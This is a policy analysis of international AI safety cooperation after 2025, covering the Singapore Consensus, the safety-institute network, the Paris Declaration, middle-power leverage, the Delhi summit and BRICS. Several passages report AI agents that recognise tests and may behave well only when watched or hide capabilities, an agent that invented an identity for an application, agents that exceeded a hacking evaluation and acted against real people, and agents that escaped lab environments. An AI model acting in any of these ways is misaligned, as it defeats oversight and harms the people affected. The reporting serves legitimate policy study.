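American and Chinese researchers have also agreed on what safety research should cover. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 and produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and academics from MIT, Stanford, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

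They divided the work into three areas. Assessment means measuring a system's risks, development means building systems that reliably do what their designers intend, and control means monitoring a system after release and stepping in when something goes wrong. They also argued that rivals can share some safety research without losing an advantage, much as competing aircraft makers share information about accidents. A method for detecting that an agent has escaped its test environment is a good candidate for sharing, since no country benefits when another fails to notice an escape.

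Agreement was fairly easy to reach because the participants spoke for themselves and the document commits no government to fund anything. As evidence of consensus, the document also isn't entirely independent of the *International AI Safety Report*, because Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua helped organise the meeting and also work on the report. But it shows that political rivalry has not split the field into American and Chinese research agendas. The two governments could start from this list if they wanted subjects for joint research.

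### Has quiet work survived because it is quiet?

A common explanation for why technical cooperation has survived is that politicians hardly notice it. The network partly fits this explanation, since its members compare methods, keep many results anonymous and never say which country's rules are better. The Trump administration publicly rejected global governance of AI while its officials hosted a workshop on how to run a test.

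But a low profile alone doesn't explain why the United States has stayed in the network. The *International AI Safety Report* is almost as cautious, since it recommends no policies, and the United States still withdrew its support. The network's usefulness to each member seems to be a better explanation. For Washington, common methods help American companies sell models abroad, and joining the discussion means CAISI can steer other governments towards NIST's approach.

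The members have avoided arguments partly by not running the most sensitive tests, and AISI's published accounts of the 2026 meetings mention no fourth joint exercise. Exchanging only general methods is a sign that shared testing is declining. By contrast, AISI's own evaluation of Claude Mythos attracted a lot of attention, and Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from it.

That episode also showed how unequal access is. The UK's AISI depends on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, and institutes without such agreements had to ask AISI what it had found. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that developers often keep control of key information. A company can offer a tester less time, an earlier version of a model or no access at all. The EU's AI Office is the only member of the network that no longer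 depends on companies' consent. If it uses its legal powers well, other members might learn more from it than from the companies, as far as the AI Act's confidentiality rules allow.

China's absence from the network is a bigger gap. The institutes have tested models in Mandarin, but without a Chinese institute. They can also test Chinese open-weight models themselves. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. These tests are useful, but they happen after anyone can download the model. Inviting China would be difficult while the United States describes the network as a way to counter authoritarian influence. A separate exchange of testing methods, perhaps through Singapore, would be easier to arrange.

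Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This is the hardest problem for joint testing, and it would remain even if every country joined. A model that knows it is being tested may behave well only during the test, or hide what it can do. The third joint exercise found early signs of this awareness. In English alone, the two agents seemed at least seven times to know they were in a simulation. One agent invented an identity for an official application, then advised using such simulations "responsibly and ethically".

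If a model recognises a test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes could all get the same wrong score, so comparing results between countries does not solve the problem. More realistic tests would help, but they can be dangerous. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute gave agents internet access during a hacking evaluation so that they would have a real attacker's tools. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people.

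AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, changed how it designs them, and resumed most of the paused work. These precautions were necessary, but an agent with less access to the outside world may more easily work out that it is being tested.

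## What can a coalition of middle powers achieve?

A coalition of middle powers can test AI models, share warnings about incidents and strengthen its members' defences, but it probably cannot control how American and Chinese companies develop AI. Middle powers are states with significant economic or diplomatic influence that cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI, such as Canada, the UK, France and Japan. Some supply things that both leaders need, including chipmaking machines. Threatening to withhold these would hurt the coalition and invite retaliation, so it is most likely to succeed at work that American companies have reason to accept.

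### Carney's case for acting together

In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Davos that the old international order had ruptured. He argued that middle powers should respond together because "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu" (transcript in World Economic Forum, *Davos 2026*, 2026). He said that great powers had begun using tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons, and that a country that bargains alone with one of them does so from weakness and ends up competing with its neighbours to be the most accommodating.

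Carney wanted different coalitions for different problems. In his only sentence on AI, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that they would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers". A hegemon is a dominant state, and a hyperscaler is a company that runs enormous data centres, such as Microsoft or Amazon.

Carney also argued that countries can build resilience more cheaply together than apart. This is true of testing, because developing a good test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen costs about as much for one government as for ten. It is less true of bargaining, where any member might do better by leaving the group and making its own deal with Washington. Carney recognized that temptation but offered little to counter it.

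His subject was independence more than safety, and the two can conflict. A government that fears dependence may put its money into a national AI company and leave little for testing. But both aims require access to the best models, because a government can't prepare for a model it isn't allowed to examine.

### Waiting for Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos was too good at exploiting software weaknesses for general release. It first gave the model to a limited group of organisations, led by large American technology companies, so they could find and fix flaws in their software. The UK's AISI could test Mythos, while institutes without their own agreement with Anthropic had to ask for its findings. Kendall, the British technology secretary, responded by promising to work with other middle powers on AI security.

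While countries outside the group waited, their banks and hospitals probably ran some of the same software, but their own experts could not use the best available model to search it for flaws. They had to hope that foreign companies would release fixes before attackers got a similar model.

Two months later the US government made the decision instead. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the June export controls required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. American customers lost access too, which probably made the controls harder to keep in place. A company able to check nationality could cut off only foreign nationals.

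A testing agreement would have helped a government that was waiting for Anthropic in April, but it might have been useless in June, because the order applied to foreigners regardless of what the company had promised them. To protect themselves against that kind of order, governments need an alternative model or enough bargaining power to make the US government hesitate to issue it.

### The Paris Declaration

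On 9 November 2026, President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. They produced the Paris Declaration, also known as the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories worded some promises much more firmly than others:

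| Subject | Promise | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Common tests | Governments, researchers and developers set up a shared framework for evaluating frontier models, with a focus on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control | "Committed to establishing", but with no deadline |
| Test results | Signatories publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | "Agree to publish", but they decide what is sensitive |
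| Shutdown | Developers build in ways to shut down models, including during training and internal use | "Commit", for models "within their control" |
| Outside evaluation | Developers support tests by qualified independent evaluators | Only "where appropriate" and consistent with existing arrangements |
| Incident warning | Signatories use common categories and share timely news of serious cyber and AI control incidents | "Recognize the value", and will explore whether a joint mechanism would help |
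| Whistleblowers | Governments offer secure and confidential channels for reporting systemic risks | "Commit to offer" |
| Liability | Laws make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | "Recognize the need" |

The shutdown promise is the most valuable because it covers models that a company has not released. The agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 were in internal environments. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the promise, but it does not help with a copy that someone else has downloaded or stolen, since the developer no longer controls it.

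The promise on outside evaluation is weak, because a company that already gives AISI a few days with a model can claim to have complied without doing any more. All signatories also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this promise is only as demanding as each country's standards. Developers of open-weight models acknowledge the danger of abliteration, a method of removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but do not promise to prevent it. A stronger promise would have been hard to get because the signatories include Mistral and Hugging Face, which depend on open models.

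The list of signatories changed quickly. The first-day list, published in *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), includes Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list also includes Sakana AI, a Japanese company, and four research and civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The British government's own account, *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), does not mention signing.

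Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, pointed out that China, Google and Meta had not signed either. Neither list includes Germany, South Korea, India, the EU itself, xAI or any Chinese developer. Most of the world's computing power is in countries that did not sign, though two of the three leading American developers did.

Nine governments signed, compared with 28 and the EU at Bletchley and 61 signatories at the Paris summit of February 2025. But the new text deals much more directly with severe risks than the Paris text did, which may be why the UK signed this time.

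The companies' promise in Seoul to stop developing a model that remains too risky has disappeared, as has the ministers' plan for shared thresholds. Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration had no enforcement mechanism and set no shared risk limits. The published versions also differ slightly. Those from the Dutch government and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list "verification" among the areas needing urgent results, but the Canadian version does not. The word doesn't appear in any of the commitments themselves.

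The signatories left the declaration open to new endorsements but set no date for another meeting and gave nobody the job of tracking progress. The promise to create a public repository of test results will be the easiest to check, because outsiders can see whether the repository exists and whether anyone adds to it.

### What leverage do they have?

Middle powers cannot outspend the leaders in AI. Brookings, citing Stanford's AI Index, puts US private investment in AI at about $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's reported $12.4 billion. The Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, much of it for AI. Any influence middle powers have over these companies must come from something the companies need.

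Market access is the most familiar source of leverage. The EU has the largest market among the possible members and already sets conditions for selling general-purpose models there. Governments are also large customers. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases, and 1% of that is twice the €10 billion of public money on offer for Europe's planned AI "gigafactories". Brookings recommends that European, Japanese and South Korean governments commit a fixed share of certain purchases to one another's suppliers. The proposal is meant to support industry, but governments could use the same contracts to promote safety by buying only models that an independent institute has tested.

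Washington could respond with tariffs or a trade investigation, as Trump threatened to do when the EU fined Google. Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, expects American developers to enlist their government whenever a European rule becomes too burdensome. He may well be right about fines, but a condition on public purchases is harder to attack, because a hospital or tax office is choosing its own software and the company can still sell to everyone else. International trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so a safety test that applied equally to European companies would be easier to defend than a preference for European products.

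Middle powers could exert the most pressure through chipmaking equipment and components. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Japan supplies wafers, materials and production equipment, and South Korea supplies the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. In theory, these countries could delay deliveries or maintenance until the United States accepted safety conditions. Existing chips would keep running, so a threat would do little to stop a training run already under way. A long embargo, however, would slow the expansion of data centres everywhere.

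An embargo would also be the most dangerous step. Brookings says Washington could punish an independent coalition by attaching conditions to licences for advanced chips, tightening the terms of cloud contracts, imposing tariffs on semiconductors, or putting pressure on security ties. American export rules already cover some equipment that foreign companies make with US technology. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands also depend on the United States for their defence. Leicht calls an embargo economically suicidal, although he thinks desperate governments might still try it. Brookings advises against using these supplies as leverage at all, which seems right, since a threat that would ruin the country making it is not very believable.

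Data centre sites and energy offer a milder kind of leverage. Canada and the Nordic countries have electricity and land that AI companies want. A host government could require strong protection against theft of model weights, or ask for some computing time for public testing. But a company that dislikes the terms can build elsewhere, and Washington can refuse to license the chips. Even Japan's domestic Noetra project remains exposed to American decisions, because its planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Hosts will have more leverage if power becomes scarce in the United States, and they would do better to agree on minimum conditions than to compete by offering weaker ones.

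Capital is less useful as a bargaining tool. Canada's pension funds and Norway's sovereign wealth fund are among the world's largest investors. They could refuse to invest in companies with poor safety practices, but American AI companies can easily find other investors. Retaliation is unlikely because the United States wants foreign investment. The money could do more at home, where public plans are small. The EU's gigafactory programme aims for about €30 billion (roughly $35 billion) in public and private money over several years, which is about 5% of what the five American companies may spend in one year.

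Middle powers also have many AI researchers, in cities such as London, Montreal, Toronto and Paris. Governments cannot stop them from taking jobs in California, and trying to would probably drive more of them away. Governments can create better jobs at home, though, and the main retaliation they would face is American companies offering higher salaries. Leicht describes a "staggeringly high" number of able people who want to help their own countries but end up working on American policy because nobody funds the alternative.

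Testing expertise is the easiest asset to use, because a credible government test can also help developers win the trust of customers and regulators. AISI is the strongest institute among the middle powers, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered its expertise to other countries on 30 November 2026. The British budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). But AISI can test an unreleased American model only while the developer and the US government allow it. An order like the one in June could shut out British testers unless it made an exception for them.

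The United States may also try to discourage coalitions before they form. Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling partners that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The obvious target was China's World AI Cooperation Organization, but as Brookings notes, the wording could also cover an independent group of American allies. It is not publicly known whether the department sent the letter. A coalition that tests models and shares warnings could easily show that it duplicates nothing in Pax Silica, though this would be harder for one that builds rival models.

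### Rules, shared models or access?

Governments do not agree on what to use this leverage for. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, suggests four ways to gain more control: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several countries.

The British government has chosen joint safety rules. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Andy Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Under the compact, people would stay in control of AI systems and be able to step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts would check their work, and governments would keep AI from people who want to do harm. Burnham told MPs that he was acting partly on a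 letter in which AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain has presented itself as an honest broker. But the United States and China are both G20 members, and the group works by consensus. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) concludes that Britain can lead but needs the support of both. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable as further obstacles. If the United States objects, Burnham will have to weaken the agreement or take a stronger one to a smaller group. The smaller group would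 be better for testing and incident reports, because a few willing governments can start that work without the rest.

Other governments want shared models and computing. On 2 December 2026 seven EU countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, which combines public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026)). Only three of the seven countries (Finland, France and the Netherlands) appear on the Paris lists, so European governments are already forming different coalitions for different purposes, much as Carney suggested.

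Brookings proposes a larger project that would also include Japan and South Korea. Members would share expensive work such as large training runs and testing, but keep control of how they used the results. Those that contributed more would get more access, and a supermajority would make the big decisions so that no single country could block them. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a plan for a European data and cloud infrastructure. Airbus had its own balance sheet, launch customers and responsibility for delivering aircraft, and it became a global competitor. Gaia-X had a standards association and little capital, and it produced no rival to the American cloud companies.

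The project would be slow and expensive. Brookings estimates that it would need several hundred billion dollars, and the first EU gigafactories are unlikely to open before mid-2028. The project could also add another competitor to the AI race. But engineers who have trained large models are better at spotting problems in models built by others, and a public laboratory could publish safety methods that a company might keep to itself. The project would do most for safety if its members set aside some of its computing power for safety tests from the start.

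A cheaper strategy is to bargain for access to American models. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme along these lines at Evian. Early access would let governments repair weak systems before attackers had the same tools. But a country that negotiates alone can lose its access after an unrelated trade dispute. A group could ask for access on behalf of all its members, with one institute running the tests and sharing the results. Companies might prefer this to giving an unreleased model to nine governments, because each additional tester increases the risk of a leak.

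### Leicht's case for national interest

Leicht thinks that safety advocates in middle powers should stop trying to influence how the United States and China develop AI. He argues that foreign rules worked best when technology policy attracted little attention and mid-level officials could settle the details. Now presidents and voters care about it, and he expects neither a Democratic nor a Republican administration to welcome foreign regulation of American AI companies. He also thinks the effort backfires, because American opponents can dismiss safety policy as a European import, and politicians at home lose patience with advocates who want to use scarce influence on a global cause.

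He would rather see them help their own countries cope with AI. Criminals may attack rich middle powers first, since their governments are less prepared. If American AI companies replace many local workers, a middle power cannot easily tax the profits to support those workers. Uneven progress could also upset military balances and start wars. All of these are safety problems that a government can address in its own interest.

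In November a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. He ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. The review didn't need any foreign government's agreement, and it will help regardless of which country's model the next attacker uses.

But Leicht separates defence from cooperation too sharply. A government cannot defend itself well against models it knows nothing about, and the developers and foreign institutes have much of the information it needs. He is also too pessimistic about using foreign law to get that information. OpenAI reported its escaped agents to the EU under the AI Act without having been fined. His prediction that enforcement will collapse once it becomes a real burden is still untested, because the Commission has not yet fined a developer under the new rules.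 Governments can follow most of his advice on resilience and still press for test results and incident reports.

### An agreement on superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign on AI risk, have published a more radical plan for middle powers to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. According to Leicht, the plan would have middle powers use all their leverage, including a threat to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He credits the organisations with being honest about how much force their goal would require.

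A serious argument for the plan is that middle powers have more reason than the United States and China to want a halt. If superintelligence escaped human control, Canadians and Norwegians would suffer along with Americans and Chinese, although their governments had no say in building it. Middle powers would also receive less of the profit if it went well. Someone who thinks disaster likely could accept great sacrifices to prevent it.

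The plan still seems unworkable, mainly because each member could gain by leaving. Suppose ten countries threatened the United States together. Washington could offer cheaper chips, early access to models and tariff relief to the first country to withdraw. Each departure would weaken the threat and make leaving more attractive to the rest. Leicht makes this objection and adds that the coalition would have no way to back down gradually. Sabotage could also start the kind of conflict in which governments race hardest and take the fewest precautions.

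A milder agreement could be useful. Middle powers could promise not to build superintelligence or host its development, and write down the terms on which the United States and China could join. They would give up little today, since none of them is close to building it, but the promise would prevent companies from developing it there to escape stricter rules at home.

Middle powers could also prepare for a crisis that changes minds in Washington and Beijing. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), another Chatham House paper, recommends drafting treaty frameworks and separate agreements in advance, with "red lines" for unacceptable risks, so that governments could adopt them quickly after a disaster. Leicht doubts the value of red lines because he cannot see the United States letting other countries dictate its AI policy. That is a good objection to imposing red lines on the United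 States, but a frightened American government might want a text it could sign within weeks. Drafters would improve the odds of adoption by consulting American and Chinese specialists now.

### Working without the two leaders

If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Norwegian power company, Norway could send the evidence to the other Paris signatories in a common format, and they could search their own networks for the same agent. If the agent belonged to OpenAI or Anthropic, the company could identify it and shut it down under the promises the company made in Paris. This would not require a treaty with the United States, although the US government could order the company to say nothing.

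The coalition could not have predicted the escape unless the company had let someone test the system beforehand, and it could not make the company stop building similar agents. Members could test a Chinese open-weight model themselves as soon as its weights were public, warn one another and refuse to buy products that used it. They could not recall the copies, and they would learn nothing about the developer's next model until its release.

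Limits on the pace of AI development would require American and Chinese consent. If both governments agreed, middle powers could help check compliance, because the Netherlands and Japan know who buys much of the world's chipmaking equipment and South Korea knows who buys its memory chips. The United States and China might accept this use of the supply chain more readily than a threat to cut off their supplies.

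Google has not signed the Paris Declaration, but Britain can try to change that now because the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. Burnham spoke to the laboratory's chair, Demis Hassabis, on 28 November, and could ask Google to sign. Parliament could go further and require frontier developers in Britain to let AISI test their models before release. Google might respond by moving sensitive work to California, so the British government would have to judge how much it could ask for before that happened.

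## What role do India, Singapore and other non-aligned states play?

Non-aligned states avoid siding with either the United States or China, and they can host AI meetings that both governments are willing to attend. India hosted one such summit in February 2026. The United States, China, the UK and most of Europe supported the summit's declaration, which does not contain the word "safety". Singapore has done more about severe risks by bringing American and Chinese researchers together, while the Gulf and African states have so far had little influence on the subject.

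### Why these states put access first

Non-alignment began in the Cold War, when India and other countries refused to join the American or the Soviet camp. In AI, it mostly concerns supply. A non-aligned government buys chips, cloud services and models from both the United States and China so that neither can cut it off completely. It also joins groups that each of them leads, without treating membership as taking sides. Kenya, for example, belongs to the network of safety institutes that the United States helped to launch, and signed the agreement founding China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

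Most of these governments put access to AI and economic development ahead of catastrophic risk. Their fullest explanation is the statement on AI that BRICS leaders adopted in July 2025. BRICS is a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as well as China and Russia. The leaders argue that every country has a right to develop and use AI. They fear that a few owners of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people) would create "new forms of technological dependence". They also suspect that technical standards could keep smaller companies and developing countries out of the market.

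The fear of dependence is reasonable. When Anthropic suspended two models worldwide in June 2026 to comply with American export controls, customers in Nairobi and São Paulo lost access, and their governments had no way to influence the decision.

Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records two other reasons given at a session in Delhi. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, talked about online fraud, scams and deepfakes, which already hurt vulnerable people in his region. Sangbu Kim, a vice president of the World Bank, said that poorer countries often passively receive frontier systems built for other conditions and other people's tolerance of risk. A minister with a small staff will naturally put scams that empty pensioners' accounts ahead of a danger that only foreign engineers can reduce.

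These are good reasons for wanting access, but not for leaving severe risks off the agenda. A poor country would probably find it harder than a rich one to contain an AI-assisted cyberattack or epidemic. Kim similarly cited a parable about a merchant who sells both a spear that pierces any shield and a shield that stops any spear. He said AI can be either the spear or the shield, and governments should pay for protection when they design a system instead of adding it afterwards.

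### What India wanted from the Delhi summit

In February 2026, India hosted the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) says the summit displayed India's ambition to be a counterweight to the United States and China, and marked a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. Within six months, AI agents had escaped from two American laboratories, so the hazards were not purely theoretical.

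In a speech at the BRICS summit in July 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi invited other leaders to Delhi. In the same speech, published by PM India as *PM's statement during the BRICS session*, he asked for global standards for checking whether digital content is authentic. This was a safety proposal of a kind, but it dealt with deception by people rather than dangerous models.

Investment was another aim. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the summit's boost at $200 billion and described the week as "thinner on binding commitments". Many participants had hoped that middle powers would find a way at the summit to shape AI, and some left with mixed feelings.

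### The Delhi declaration and its signatories

The declaration was due on Friday 20 February and came out late the next day. At first 86 countries and two organisations, the EU and a UN fund for farming, endorsed it. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, bringing the total to 91 countries and organisations. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists the United States, China, the UK, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran among them. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the list.

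Few political texts have all those signatories. They signed partly because the declaration requires nothing of them. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about three pages, and the signatories mostly "take note" of projects such as a collection of successful uses of AI and a playbook on training workers.

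The Delhi declaration also avoided the themes that had reportedly deterred the Trump administration from signing the Paris summit declaration a year earlier. It does not contain the words "multilateral", "inclusive", "diversity" or "environment", and refers instead to "multistakeholder engagement" and energy efficiency. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, could therefore reject global governance of AI at the Delhi summit while his government endorsed the declaration.

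Britain's signature is harder to explain. Britain had objected that the Paris text had too little on global governance and national security, and the Delhi text has even less. The British government may have decided that one refusal was enough to make its point, or it may not have wanted to be the only major power left out.

### How the wording changed after Bletchley

The Bletchley governments warned of catastrophic harm and said that the companies building the most capable systems had a particularly strong responsibility for testing them. They treated development and the digital divide as secondary subjects.

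The Delhi declaration reversed the order. One of its seven sections concerns "Secure and Trusted AI", and the strongest sentence in that section recognises the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that allow innovation. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the declaration. It does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, or distinguish frontier models from others. None of its projects would help a government determine whether a new model was dangerous.

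The security section contains one useful idea, a "Trusted AI Commons" where anyone could find testing tools, benchmarks and good practice. This would help countries that cannot afford to develop their own tests, provided somebody pays to keep the tools up to date.

Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes two separate promises by companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Under the first, companies would provide evidence about how people use AI. The second concerns testing models in more languages and cultural settings. Both are much weaker than the promise companies made in Seoul in 2024 to stop developing a model that remained too dangerous. But the language tests could improve safety, since the institute network has found that safeguards are often weaker outside English.

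### Did the broad agenda crowd out safety?

In *The AI Governance Void* (2026), Global Partners Digital, a group that works on human rights and technology, complained that the summit covered almost every subject connected with AI, which made it hard to build a coalition around any of them. It also criticised the host, India, for its "visible cosiness" with the companies whose investment the country wanted.

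The first complaint is fair, because delegates could discuss safety all week without it reaching the declaration. AI Safety Connect, which holds meetings alongside the summits, ran a full day of panels and demonstrations and closed-door talks with industry. At its session for policymakers, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said that governments and companies should occasionally slow down or pause to test their systems. He called incident reporting and transparency the most important infrastructure to build now, and said that they might eventually lead to an international response centre. Digital Watch noted that 25 organisations in nine countries had by then reported on their practices under the G7's code of conduct. None of this needed a new treaty, but the declaration did not mention incidents.

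Global Partners Digital thinks campaigners should concentrate on a few goals achievable within two years, such as common incident reports and "red lines" for certain uses of AI. To support the case for red lines, it cited the US government's decision to cut ties with Anthropic because the company would not remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That example is weaker evidence than the group suggests, because the United States could have refused to sign a red line on military AI, or signed one and ignored it. Incident reporting is the better place to start because it requires much less of the most powerful governments.

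The complaint about cosiness applies to France as well as India, since France also used its summit to attract investment. India, as the poorer country, has more justification for doing so. The danger is that a host that needs data centres will avoid asking anything difficult of the guests who might build them.

### How Singapore brings the two sides together

Singapore has worked on severe risks more directly than India has. Its safety institute led much of the joint testing by the network of safety institutes, and the country hosted the researchers who wrote the Singapore Consensus.

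Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, told the Delhi session that a small state cannot dictate the rules for AI from elsewhere, but can turn scientific findings into workable policy. She compared this with the arrival of the Airbus A380, a very large airliner that leaves strong turbulence behind it. Before regulators could decide how far back the next aircraft had to stay, engineers had to study and test the turbulence under different conditions rather than speculate about it.

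The comparison explains why Singapore puts so much effort into testing methods, but AI regulators have a harder task because a company may replace its model before the testers have finished, whereas an A380 behaves much the same from one year to the next. Teo acknowledged the pace of change. She said Singapore was preparing a second edition of the research priorities and wanted practical testing tools as well as more frameworks.

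Singapore has some advantages as a host. It has no leading frontier developer to protect, trades heavily with both the United States and China, and has enough technical staff to contribute to the meetings it hosts. But its successes have mostly been with researchers, who don't have to represent their governments. China does not belong to the network of AI safety institutes, so Singapore's work there does not bring Chinese and American officials together.

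Singapore's neighbours are trying a regional approach through the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which Malaysia established while it chaired ASEAN in 2025. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that rules may be "strong on paper" but have no effect unless an agency can enforce them. He wanted permanent institutions so that the work would outlast the governments that began it. The network will need money and staff to achieve this, and it is too early to say whether members will provide them.

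### Can BRICS be neutral with China in it?

BRICS is mainly a test of whether countries such as India and Brazil can work closely with China on AI without adopting its policy. The United States is not a member, so the group is a poor test of whether rivals can meet.

The 2025 statement, written while Brazil held the chair, contains much that China also wants. The leaders put the UN at the centre of AI governance, defended each state's right to regulate AI in its own way, and called for easier access to AI technology and "critical components", which would include advanced chips. The statement covers only non-military uses. India and Brazil have their own reasons for holding these views, so their agreement with China does not prove that they are following its orders.

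The statement is stronger on safety than the Delhi declaration. The leaders said that humans should keep "ultimate authority and oversight", and that developers should design systems so that others can detect and prevent misuse such as fraud and cyberattacks. They also asked for a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence, but most of the paragraph on that subject is about speeding up economic growth and preventing a few owners from controlling the technology, and it does not mention that humans might lose control of it altogether.

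BRICS added little on AI in 2026, when India was in the chair. Its foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement in May because of the war in Iran, so India published a chair's statement, which Backer (2026) reproduces in *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting*. On 12 September, the leaders adopted a declaration by consensus after negotiators had dealt with differences between Iran and the UAE, according to Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026). The main AI passage, as reported in Webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026), closely follows the ministers' text from May, which suggests that AI was one of the easier subjects to agree on.

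In that passage, the leaders called for AI to be safe and secure, promised to carry out the 2025 statement, and praised both India's summit and China's conference in Shanghai. Praising both is typical of the group, because neither India nor China can let the other take the lead on AI.

Even so, China has more influence than the even-handed wording implies. At least seven of the ten BRICS members had signed up to the World AI Cooperation Organization by the end of July 2026, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, which Caixin Global named among the founders. In 2025, a China-BRICS centre for AI cooperation set up a committee of companies and released guidance for AI firms expanding abroad, according to China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025). *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (朱, 2026) reports that China will also take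 over the chair in 2027.

The other BRICS members will limit what China can do with the group. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai lists several divisions among them, including different approaches to regulation and different degrees of dependence on Western technology. India would have little reason to let BRICS become an extension of a Chinese organisation. BRICS is therefore not simply a Chinese instrument, though it isn't neutral between Washington and Beijing.

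Its most practical contribution may come from banking. The September declaration mentions annual cyber exercises and a BRICS channel for rapidly sharing information about financial-sector security. If members used them to share news of attacks by AI agents, they would get the regular practice that the new US-China incident channel still lacks.

### The Gulf's computers and Africa's languages

The Gulf states have cheap energy and enough money for very large data centres. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among the first users. In return, American partners want their Gulf counterparts to distance themselves from China. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

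The UAE and Saudi Arabia still have ties to China. The UAE and China are both members of BRICS, and researchers at an Emirati university built their K2 Think model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023. Using technology from both the US and China is easier with models than with chips, because anyone can download Qwen without a Chinese export licence, while Washington can block shipments of Nvidia processors.

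That dependence limits what the Gulf governments can ask for. In principle, they could require companies to give public testers time on the machines they host. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia appears to have done so, although both endorsed the Bletchley and Delhi declarations. Their most useful role in safety is probably protecting the weights of American models stored in their data centres from theft.

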